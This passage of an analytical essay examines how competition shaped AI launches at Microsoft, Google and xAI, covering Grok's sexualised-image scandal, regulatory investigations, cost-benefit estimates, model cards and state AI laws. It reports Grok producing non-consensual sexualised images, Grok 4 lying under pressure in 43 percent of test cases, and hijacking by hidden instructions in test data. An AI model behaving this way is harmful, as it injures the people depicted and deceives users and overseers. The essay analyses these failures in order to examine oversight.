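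Grok's growth is harder to ignore because it happened during the scandal. Its average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January 2026 were 72 percent higher than in the same period of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. In January it entered the top ten of Apple's free apps, and it reached first place in some countries. Musk boasted about the rankings and said heavy use was slowing Grok down.

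If Grok had, say, 100,000 downloads a day in December, a 72 percent rise would add 72,000 a day, or nearly 1.4 million over the 19 days. Some of those people presumably wanted to undress someone in a photograph. Others may have been curious after reading about Grok in the news, or wanted to edit ordinary pictures. Musk was also promoting a new model at the time, and people often try new apps in January. The download figures also don't show whether people were still using the app in February.

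We therefore can't say that the scandal caused the whole increase, but the increase is strong evidence against the idea that users quickly abandon a company whose product harms others. In the race model by Han and colleagues, a careless developer always loses money when it is exposed, but Grok's downloads rose in January 2026 even though people around the world learned what it was doing.

### Contracts, investors and staff

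Large customers and investors didn't abandon xAI either. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 6 January 2026, while users were still making sexualised pictures of strangers with Grok, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. Both deals must have been under discussion before the failures, so they are weaker evidence of who would have begun talks afterwards. But the Defense Department and the investors could have withdrawn or delayed the announcements, and they didn't. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

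Microsoft's wider AI strategy was profitable by the autumn of 2023. Meyer thought the company was benefiting from selling generative AI before fixing faults such as invented facts, though he warned against drawing firm conclusions from one quarter. Most of the income came from business customers who rented computing power, and very little of it can have depended on whether Bing's chatbot launched in February or May. The income still shows what Microsoft's leaders thought they might lose by appearing slow.

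The failures had little visible effect on the people in charge. Pichai, Nadella and Musk all kept their positions. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, but she didn't give them as her reason. The three senior safety staff who left xAI announced their departures before the scandal over sexualised images became public, so it can't have prompted them to leave. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for a manager to deal with law enforcement. Those salaries are a very small cost for a company that had just raised $20 billion.

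### Investigations and fines

Neither Microsoft nor Google is known to have paid a fine over Sydney, Bard's advertisement or Gemini's pictures. Rudeness and historical inaccuracy are rarely illegal. Grok's image editing is the only one of these failures that could lead to large legal penalties, because sexualised pictures of real people are often illegal and sexualised pictures of children almost always are.

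Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 3 February it decided that xAI, which had developed the tool, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom could still investigate X, where users shared the pictures. It tested X and Grok during February and March using accounts that its researchers controlled.

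In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints about it. It had also found that some pornography was available to users who hadn't proved their age, but it dropped that part for the time being because X had fixed the problem. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports the more serious finding that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. The investigation had been running for nine months by then.

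Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that if the regulator concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before reaching a final decision. Ofcom hadn't issued that notice by 14 October, but it promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to block a site.

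The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, and had not decided the case when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She fears that if the Commission can't enforce the law here, where the material is plainly illegal, it will struggle to enforce it on disinformation and addictive design. The American government is pressing Europe to enforce the act less strictly.

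The Commission already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaching transparency rules, not as a penalty for Grok. X is challenging the fine in court, and the United States has joined the case on Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plans for correcting its conduct, at least for the moment, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026).

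French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy over the pictures to raise X's value, according to a March 2026 report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle cites. If that were true, he would have expected to gain from the scandal rather than lose by it. It remains a suspicion, and the rise in downloads doesn't prove that he planned it.

California's attorney general had opened an investigation by the beginning of February 2026, and private lawsuits followed. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and failed to use industry-standard safeguards. Lawsuits like these can take years, but a successful one could be expensive. Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over Facebook's face recognition, and it shut down the feature eight months after a court approved the deal.

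Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January 2026, within about two weeks of the first reports. Malaysia restored access after about two weeks and Indonesia after about three, once xAI had promised safeguards. The blocks took away users immediately, whereas a fine might take years, but neither market was important enough for a short block to cost xAI much.

| Authority | What it did about Grok's images | Latest known position |
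|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (Britain) | Opened a case against X in January 2026 | No provisional notice by 14 October |
| European Commission | Opened a case against X in January 2026 | Undecided on 3 December |
| French prosecutors | Investigated the controversy | Suspected in March that Musk had encouraged it |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation | Still investigating in early February |
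| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Restored access within about three weeks |

Companies may face stricter rules next time. The EU AI Act's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December 2026. The act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for practices it prohibits. Vergnolle doubts that another rule will help much if the authorities don't enforce the ones they have.

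### Was it worth waiting?

We can apply the deterrence condition to Bard and Grok by comparing the likely gain with the expected extra cost of failure, though we have to guess several of the numbers.

Suppose that waiting six weeks to announce Bard would have reduced Google's chance of an embarrassing failure from 30 percent to 10. Microsoft told investors in February 2023 that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. If Google feared losing one point for two years by waiting, the expected gain from announcing early was about $4 billion in revenue. The failure probabilities, the one point and the two years are all guesses, and the $4 billion ignores the cost of earning the revenue.

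The cost of failure depends on how much of the $84 billion abnormal fall we blame on the error.

| Share of the fall due to the error | Cost of failure | Expected extra cost (20%) | Better choice, if the gain is $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $84 billion | $16.8 billion | Wait |
| A quarter | $21 billion | $4.2 billion | Wait, but only just |
| A tenth | $8.4 billion | $1.7 billion | Announce early |

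On these numbers, Google should have waited if the error caused more than about 24 percent of the fall. It could easily have caused less, since the shares recovered in two months and analysts talked so much about Microsoft. The fall in the share price therefore doesn't prove that Google was wrong to hurry.

Not checking the advertisement, however, was a bad bet. Suppose a check would have taken a day and reduced the chance of failure by the same 20 percentage points. Losing one point of the search market for that day would have cost about $5.5 million, so checking was worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $27 million, which is far less than even a small fraction of the fall.

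xAI could offer image editing in Grok with few limits or with limits like those of its rivals. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. If the looser limits brought 10 million lasting users, each worth $10 a year for two years, the gain would be $200 million. Because Grok often complied with requests to undress people, I assume a 90 percent chance of a scandal with few limits and a 20 percent chance with strict ones. The estimate of monthly users comes from a source, but the other figures are guesses.

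If X's revenue is about $3 billion a year, which is another guess, the Commission could legally fine it up to $180 million and Ofcom up to $300 million, or $480 million in total. But a company would expect to pay less. If there is a 50 percent chance of fines at half the maximum, the expected amount is $120 million. Adding a guess of $100 million for lawsuits and lost advertising brings the expected cost of a scandal to $220 million.

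| Assumption | Gain | Cost of a scandal | Expected extra cost (70%) | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines likely to be small or absent | $200 million | $220 million | $154 million | Few limits |
| Maximum fines certain | $200 million | $580 million | $406 million | Strict limits |
| Maximum fines certain, but growth adds 1 percent to xAI's value | $2.5 billion | $580 million | $406 million | Few limits |

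Fines that were both certain and heavy would change the decision in the second row of the table, but not in the third. At SpaceX's price of $250 billion, a 1 percent increase in xAI's value is worth $2.5 billion, more than six times the expected extra cost. A scandal would have to cost about $3.6 billion to outweigh that gain. Fines could come closer to that amount if regulators could count the revenue of Musk's other companies, and a court could in principle award very large damages. The table excludes the harm to the people in an estimated 3 million sexualised images, because xAI pays for that harm only if it is forced to.

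## Did later launches change?

A company that expects to gain more from launching early than it would lose from a scandal has little financial reason to launch its next product differently. It still has good reason to fix the fault that embarrassed it, but a monopolist would too, so we learn almost nothing about the effects of competition from the fix. We learn more if the company changes how it tests and approves products, and most if it becomes willing to miss a launch date while a rival moves ahead.

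### Microsoft

Microsoft limited Bing's conversations to five turns on 17 February 2023 and began relaxing the limit within a week. It first raised the limit to six turns (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and had reached 30 by the start of June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023). Microsoft had blamed the hostile replies on sessions of 15 or more questions, so a limit of 30 made sense only if the company thought it had fixed the chatbot. No second Sydney scandal followed. We would also expect a company that was learning from its release to raise the limit in steps.

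During the same weeks, Microsoft laid off some of the people whose job was to anticipate such faults. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the Ethics and Society team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft dismissed the remaining members on 6 March.

Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting held after that reorganisation, which is better evidence of Microsoft's motive than the cuts are. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Nadella and Scott were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models "into customers hands at a very high speed". He said this was why he was moving most of the team's members. When one of them asked him to reconsider, he said the pressures remained the same. Montgomery named no competitor in the remarks Platformer quotes,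 and ChatGPT was not yet public. But former members said the leadership lost interest in their long-term work as it focused on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals.

Microsoft replied that it was spending more on responsible AI overall and had added people to its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. The dismissals were part of 10,000 company-wide job cuts. One former employee said that product designers often couldn't see how the office's principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them. We can't tell whether later products were worse without the team, but Microsoft evidently didn't conclude from the Sydney episode, three weeks before the dismissals, that it needed more people to do this work.

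Microsoft was more cautious with Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen so that users can search for anything they have seen. It announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to offer a preview on its new Copilot+ PCs from 18 June. After security experts objected, Microsoft at first kept the date but switched the feature off by default and added encryption. Then, on 13 June, it pulled Recall from the launch and said volunteers in its Windows Insider programme would test it first, as Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) explains. The volunteers received it in November, and according to GeekWire all owners of the new PCs got it nearly a year after the announcement.

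Recall is the best example of one of the three companies accepting a long delay before a product had harmed anyone. It is weaker evidence about racing, because the computers themselves still went on sale on 18 June, and Microsoft mentioned no competitor about to offer something similar. The company attributed the change to a company-wide security programme and to feedback, and didn't mention Bing. Recall shows that Microsoft would delay a feature when it had little to lose by waiting, but not that it would have delayed a chatbot while Google was preparing one.

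Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, allows a closer comparison. In 2022 Microsoft's Ethics and Society team found that users could imitate an artist almost perfectly by typing the artist's name and a medium such as painting. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in its test countries without blocking them, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

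By 2026 the same product could use Microsoft's own model, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company tested the model's predecessor without safeguards, added filters, attacked it with hostile prompts and tried it on an outside benchmark. It then tightened the filters on pictures of children, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. For MAI-Image-2, staff also checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand. This process was far more thorough than any we know of from 2022, but it concentrated on violence, nudity and child safety, and the case study doesn't mention the artists.

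Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a program then assigns the requirements it must meet. Another 450 or so proposals went through a stricter review for sensitive uses. The company doesn't say how many products these reviews stopped or delayed, so we can't judge whether they affect launch dates.

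Microsoft's recent cautious launches partly repeat its approach with Bing's chatbot, which also began as a limited preview. Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork, an AI agent for office work, to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. It offered MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, to selected customers before a public preview in August. With Bing, the waiting list didn't prevent the Sydney scandal.

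Microsoft also sells other companies' models, and in its catalogue entry for Grok 4 it warns that its own tests found the model less aligned than others it offered and more likely to produce harmful content. Microsoft disclosed these poor results to customers but still sold the model.

### Google

Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February 2024, and five days later Pichai sent employees a memo about it. Albergotti (2024) printed the memo in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. Pichai promised "structural changes", updated product guidelines, and improved launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming. He didn't say Google would take longer over anything, and he urged staff to keep building on the AI announcements of the previous few weeks. Albergotti thought the affair showed how quickly Google was moving under competitive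 pressure to speed up product development.

SiliconANGLE (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Google allowed Gemini to draw people only after several internal reviews, but hadn't tested all the ways the feature could produce unexpected results. If the report is right, adding another review of the same kind would have done little good.

Google expected to let users make pictures of people again in a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*, but it took about six months. In late August 2024, Google began restoring the feature for paying customers, though it still refused to depict children or draw identifiable individuals realistically. ChatGPT's paying users could make pictures of people throughout those months. Google therefore went much longer than planned without a feature that its main rival offered, which is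 hard to explain if competition leaves companies no choice. However, the feature was minor, and Google was under close scrutiny after the failure.

Google responded differently when AI Overviews failed. The feature puts an AI-written summary above the usual search results. Google opened it to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, less than three months after Pichai's memo. Within two weeks people were sharing summaries that suggested putting glue on pizza, based on an old forum joke, and eating a small rock every day, based on a satirical article. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said the company had tested the feature extensively but that nothing compared with millions of people making unusual searches.

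Volunteers had also been trying the feature for a year before the launch, so Google hadn't put it together in a few weeks. That long trial weakens the argument that a longer limited release would have prevented the failures of 2023. The volunteers probably asked more ordinary questions than people looking for mistakes. As with the pictures of people, Google had failed to test a type of request. Pichai had promised better evaluations, but Google hadn't closed that gap by May.

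Google restricted AI Overviews and excluded some unreliable sources, but it didn't withdraw the feature as it had the pictures. Search is its main business, and rivals were offering direct answers to questions. Microsoft similarly held back Recall but still sold the computers that were supposed to include it. Both companies held back a feature they could do without and kept a more valuable product on the market.

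In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the report known as a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports at a White House meeting in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the card "meager" and found the delay worrying. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would come with the final version. It had labelled the March release experimental. As with Bard, the label allowed Google to release a product to the public while treating part of the safety work as unfinished.

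At the end of April, Google added a line about outside testers to the card but didn't name them, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its 2024 commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. The institute's tests could therefore help Google improve the model, but they couldn't have influenced the decision to launch it.

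Google may have finished its tests in March and written them up in April, so the late card doesn't prove that it tested too little. But outsiders had no way to check this when people began using the model. Google did better with Gemini 3 in November 2025, when it published a model card on launch day and said it had given the UK institute early access. It still didn't state in the card how long the tests had taken.

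### xAI

xAI didn't delay Grok 4 after Grok's antisemitic posts. During the hour-long presentation the next day, neither Musk nor xAI's staff mentioned them, as Axios noted. Musk had said earlier that day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix it.

Grok 4 soon repeated the earlier model's failure. When users asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. When users asked its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. A test as simple as asking the model its name could have caught the first problem, but the jokes were only a day old when Grok 4 launched, so xAI would have had to run the test in the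 last few hours or postpone the presentation.

Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI and director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had run its tests properly, which nobody outside xAI could tell. xAI hadn't published safety reports for its earlier models either. The missing report therefore shows that xAI was still less open than its competitors, but not that it had become less careful.

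xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests. It also reports that on a test of problems in virology laboratories, the version on xAI's website scored 71 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts, and that xAI had added filters against help with biological weapons. The public had been using the model for six weeks before the company disclosed this.

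The card describes the versions available when xAI wrote it, including safeguards in their instructions, so it doesn't show what xAI had tested by 9 July or whether Grok 4 would have done as well on its first day. It covers the website and the service for software developers, but gives no separate results for the Grok account on X, which had praised Hitler. The test closest to the July failure is a new one for political bias. It compares the tone of Grok's answers to mirrored questions about opposing groups, so a chatbot that was equally offensive to both could still do well.

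On the same day, xAI published a risk management framework, a document that sets out how a developer will handle severe risks. xAI (2025) describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits the company to very little. One threshold allowed xAI to release a model that lied in up to half the cases on a test that pressures it to lie. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases. A forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk.

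xAI published its next cards more promptly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, states that the company ran its evaluations before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on the day of that model's launch in November and describes testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's. This is a real change in the release process within about four months.

However, the tests missed something. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (dated 7 April 2026) reports results from a newer tool that puts a model in detailed scenarios to see how it behaves.

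| Model | Went along with misuse in chat | Went along with misuse as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 19% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 33% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14% | 18% |

Grok 4.1 was therefore considerably easier to misuse than the model it updated, and xAI had released it after tests like those it used for Grok 4. The company deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes one of its releases look bad. Grok 4.20 also did worse than Grok 4 on two older tests. It carried out 30 percent of a set of malicious tasks, up from 14 percent, and instructions hidden in its data hijacked it in 33 percent of attempts, up from 2 percent. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, because xAI credited much of Grok 4's success to extra safety instructions, and the newer model's card doesn't mention using the same ones. The model was already public when xAI wrote that it would look for further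 safeguards.

Outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20, mainly for catastrophic risks. The model card doesn't give the model's release date or how long the evaluators had. It also lists no test of image editing, although Grok's pictures had become an international scandal three months earlier and Grok 4.20 could use xAI's separate image generator.

### The limits on Grok's pictures

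xAI took two steps to control the pictures. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, whom it could in theory identify more easily, as Fortune (2026) reported. Critics said that the company was simply charging for the abuse. Five days later X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. These applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

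Reuters tested Grok's new limits in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told it that the person hadn't consented, and often that the person was vulnerable. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the numbers.

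| Dates | Requests | Sexualised pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 and 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Some of the earlier requests may have reached Grok before the new limits were fully in place, so the later results are a fairer test. They look a little better, but with so few requests, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Grok returned a message that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In the other cases where it didn't produce the requested image, it often returned an error message or an image of someone else. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

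The reporters did find that the Grok account was no longer posting large numbers of sexualised pictures publicly on X. xAI had fixed the publicly visible part of the problem but left much of it in the separate chatbot. In October 2026, Ofcom found that Grok was still making such pictures, which suggests that more time hadn't solved the problem.

After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build programs that detect abuse and threats to children, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, so even a few hires would be a large increase. But they would affect the next launch only if they could postpone it, and Musk reportedly overruled objections to the pictures last time.

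### Before and after

| Launch | Did the company heed a warning? | Did it disclose the testing time? | Was there a system card at launch? | Was it a limited release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Apparently not | Only a start date for red-teaming | No | Yes, waiting list |
| Recall, planned for June 2024 | Yes, from security experts | Partly: a public test from November | Not comparable | Yes, volunteers first |
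| Copilot Cowork, March 2026 | None known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bard, March 2023 | Partly | No | No | Yes, waiting list in two countries |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None known | No | No, about three weeks late | "Experimental" label |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | None known | No | Yes | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | None known | No | No, six weeks late | No |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
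| Grok 4.20, 2026 | None known | No | Model already public when the card appeared | Not stated |

The largest improvement is in publishing system cards. All three companies have published more about their tests since their failures, and by late 2025 Google and xAI could do so on launch day. But none of them has said how long it tested any of these models, so we can't tell whether they now test for longer or only describe their testing better.

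The table also doesn't show how much each launch mattered. Recall is the only launch where a company clearly heeded a warning before release, and it was the one with the least visible competition. The companies may have become more careful about products like Bing or Grok, but outsiders wouldn't know about a delay that nobody announced.

### Embarrassment, customers or law?

Embarrassment explains most of the quickest changes. Microsoft capped the length of conversations, Google suspended the generation of pictures of people, and xAI limited image editing, each within about three weeks of the start of its scandal. Microsoft and Google acted without any known order from a regulator. xAI's motive is less clear, because India's IT ministry had ordered X to restrict Grok's sexualised content on 2 January 2026, a week before the first limits. These changes were mostly fixes to products already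 released, and companies relaxed or narrowed some of them after public attention moved on.

Customers had more influence where the product was for businesses or involved private data. Microsoft said people had to trust Recall before they could get its full value. It also says customers' requests for concrete guidance helped shape the cards for applications and platforms that it began publishing in 2026. It had published 20 of these by the time of its report. xAI had a similar incentive to publish a card for Grok 4, since Microsoft refers buyers to that card in its catalogue. But customers' wishes can also work against safety, as they did with Grok's pictures.

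Law best explains several of the documents. xAI dated a new version of its framework 31 December 2025, the day before California's law on frontier AI took effect, and xAI (2025) says that it complies with that law. Grok was producing sexualised pictures of strangers on X that week. The next version, which xAI (2026) dated 30 June, uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Microsoft says it revised its model cards partly to meet European and Californian rules.

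The law's influence also shows in what xAI refused to change. X promised to block revealing pictures of real people in places "where such content is illegal", and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. If the company had acted mainly out of embarrassment, it would have had little reason to treat a person in Texas differently from one in London.

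The Grok 4 card is harder to explain. xAI published it after weeks of criticism, but also less than three weeks after the European Union's new duties for developers of general-purpose AI began to apply, and stated in it that the model was available in the EU. xAI may have wanted to quiet its critics, satisfy business customers and comply with European law.

Governments have also obtained earlier access to models by agreement. Microsoft and xAI are among the companies that agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. These tests focus on national security and large-scale threats to public safety. They could add a useful check independent of the company's own staff, but only if the two bodies receive a model early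 enough for a bad result to affect its release.

### What the new state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of those assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the act protects employees who raise concerns.

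SB 53 requires a report by the time a model launches, but it doesn't set a minimum testing time. A company could test a model for two days and still meet the reporting rule by publishing an accurate report before launch. If Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were large enough for the law to cover, it would have required their reports sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily have given anyone more time to test them.

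The Grok 4.20 card lists the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The Grok 4 card had no such list. SB 53 requires all of these items, so the law probably led the company to add them. The newer card still doesn't include the number of days anyone spent testing the model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, sooner than California requires. Neither law specifies how long companies must test before a launch.

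Both laws mainly cover catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An insulting chatbot, a false advertisement or an inaccurate picture of the Founding Fathers wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. Grok's sexualised pictures wouldn't either, however many people they harmed, so other laws have to deal with them.

SB 53 could still lengthen testing if a company set a minimum testing period in its own framework, because it would then have to follow it. But a company that wants to be free to match a rival's launch has a reason not to set one, and xAI's first framework listed procedures it "may" use. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Each law allows up to $1 million for a first violation, while Google would lose about $5.5 million in revenue if its share of the search market fell by one percentage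 point for a single day.

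## Do the lessons carry over to more dangerous systems?

Like the new state laws, AI companies treat catastrophic risks separately from ordinary failures. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prepares for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It tracks three of them: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A chatbot insulting a journalist is not one of them, so a company could be careless about that and still take great care with a system that might help someone start an epidemic.

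### Why companies might behave the same way

Companies that rushed their chatbots may rush dangerous systems out of habit. The same executives decide on both, and a manager who has overruled reviewers several times without serious consequences will find it easier to do so again. Rosie Campbell expressed the same worry in her testimony about setting precedents. GPT-4o is the best evidence that the habit may carry over, because OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into a week.

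Good habits can persist too. Anthropic (2026) says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules on catastrophic risk that it adopted in 2023, gave it a reason to develop stronger safeguards. To comply, it built classifiers that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025. If habits persist, we should expect each company to treat dangerous systems much as it treated earlier ones, so some may be careful.

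The reward for coming first may also be larger than it was for chatbots. Several companies could share the chatbot market, so Google lost much less by coming second than it had feared. But some analysts believe that the first country to build an AI far more intelligent than people could dominate all the others, as Rendall and colleagues explain. They quote President Trump's version of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Other analysts think that spies would soon erase any lead. As with chatbots, people can hurry because they believe the winner will take everything, even if that belief is mistaken.

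Finally, the developer would bear only a small part of the cost of a very large disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $1 trillion and that launching early adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing the world $20 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If being first is worth $15 billion, the company gains by launching early. Its maximum expected loss would be the same if the disaster were 20 times smaller, so once a disaster is large enough to wipe out the company, any further increase in its size gives shareholders no further reason to wait.

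### Why they might be more careful

Microsoft could cap Bing's conversations within days, and Google could switch off a feature. Executives who launched early because they could fix faults later can't use that argument for a system that gives someone the means to make a pathogen. This is a good reason to expect more caution, but only if the company can tell that it has built a dangerous system.

Measuring the risk from more dangerous systems has proved difficult. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added safeguards despite this uncertainty. A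 company under more pressure, or with less money, could use the same uncertainty to justify launching without them.

The calculation for shareholders leaves out the harm a catastrophe could do to the people who run the company, and some of them take that possibility very seriously. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". But Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best, and hadn't resigned. Fear for their own lives evidently doesn't make everyone stop. As in the race models, people who expect others to build the system anyway may think stopping would make them little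 safer.

Governments watch severe risks more closely than they watched Sydney, but they don't always want companies to slow down. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The dispute wasn't about testing, but it shows that a government can punish restraint and that a competitor may quickly take the business. But consumers sent Claude to the top of Apple's download chart within days.

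### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to first rigorously confirm that this has happened. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

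OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. This is partly sensible, because a company protects few people by refusing to provide a weapon recipe that anyone can get from another chatbot. But small increases in risk can add up across companies. Suppose the rival has created a 10 percent chance of disaster, and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. If five companies each did the same, they would together add one percentage point, even though each had met its own condition.

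The promise to remain more protective than the rival stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards can't use the clause. But every careful company could still fall to just above the level of the most careless one. If three developers' safeguards score 90, 80 and 30 out of 100, the clause would let the first two fall to the low thirties, provided they judged the added risk to be small.

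Anthropic changed its policy more deeply in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

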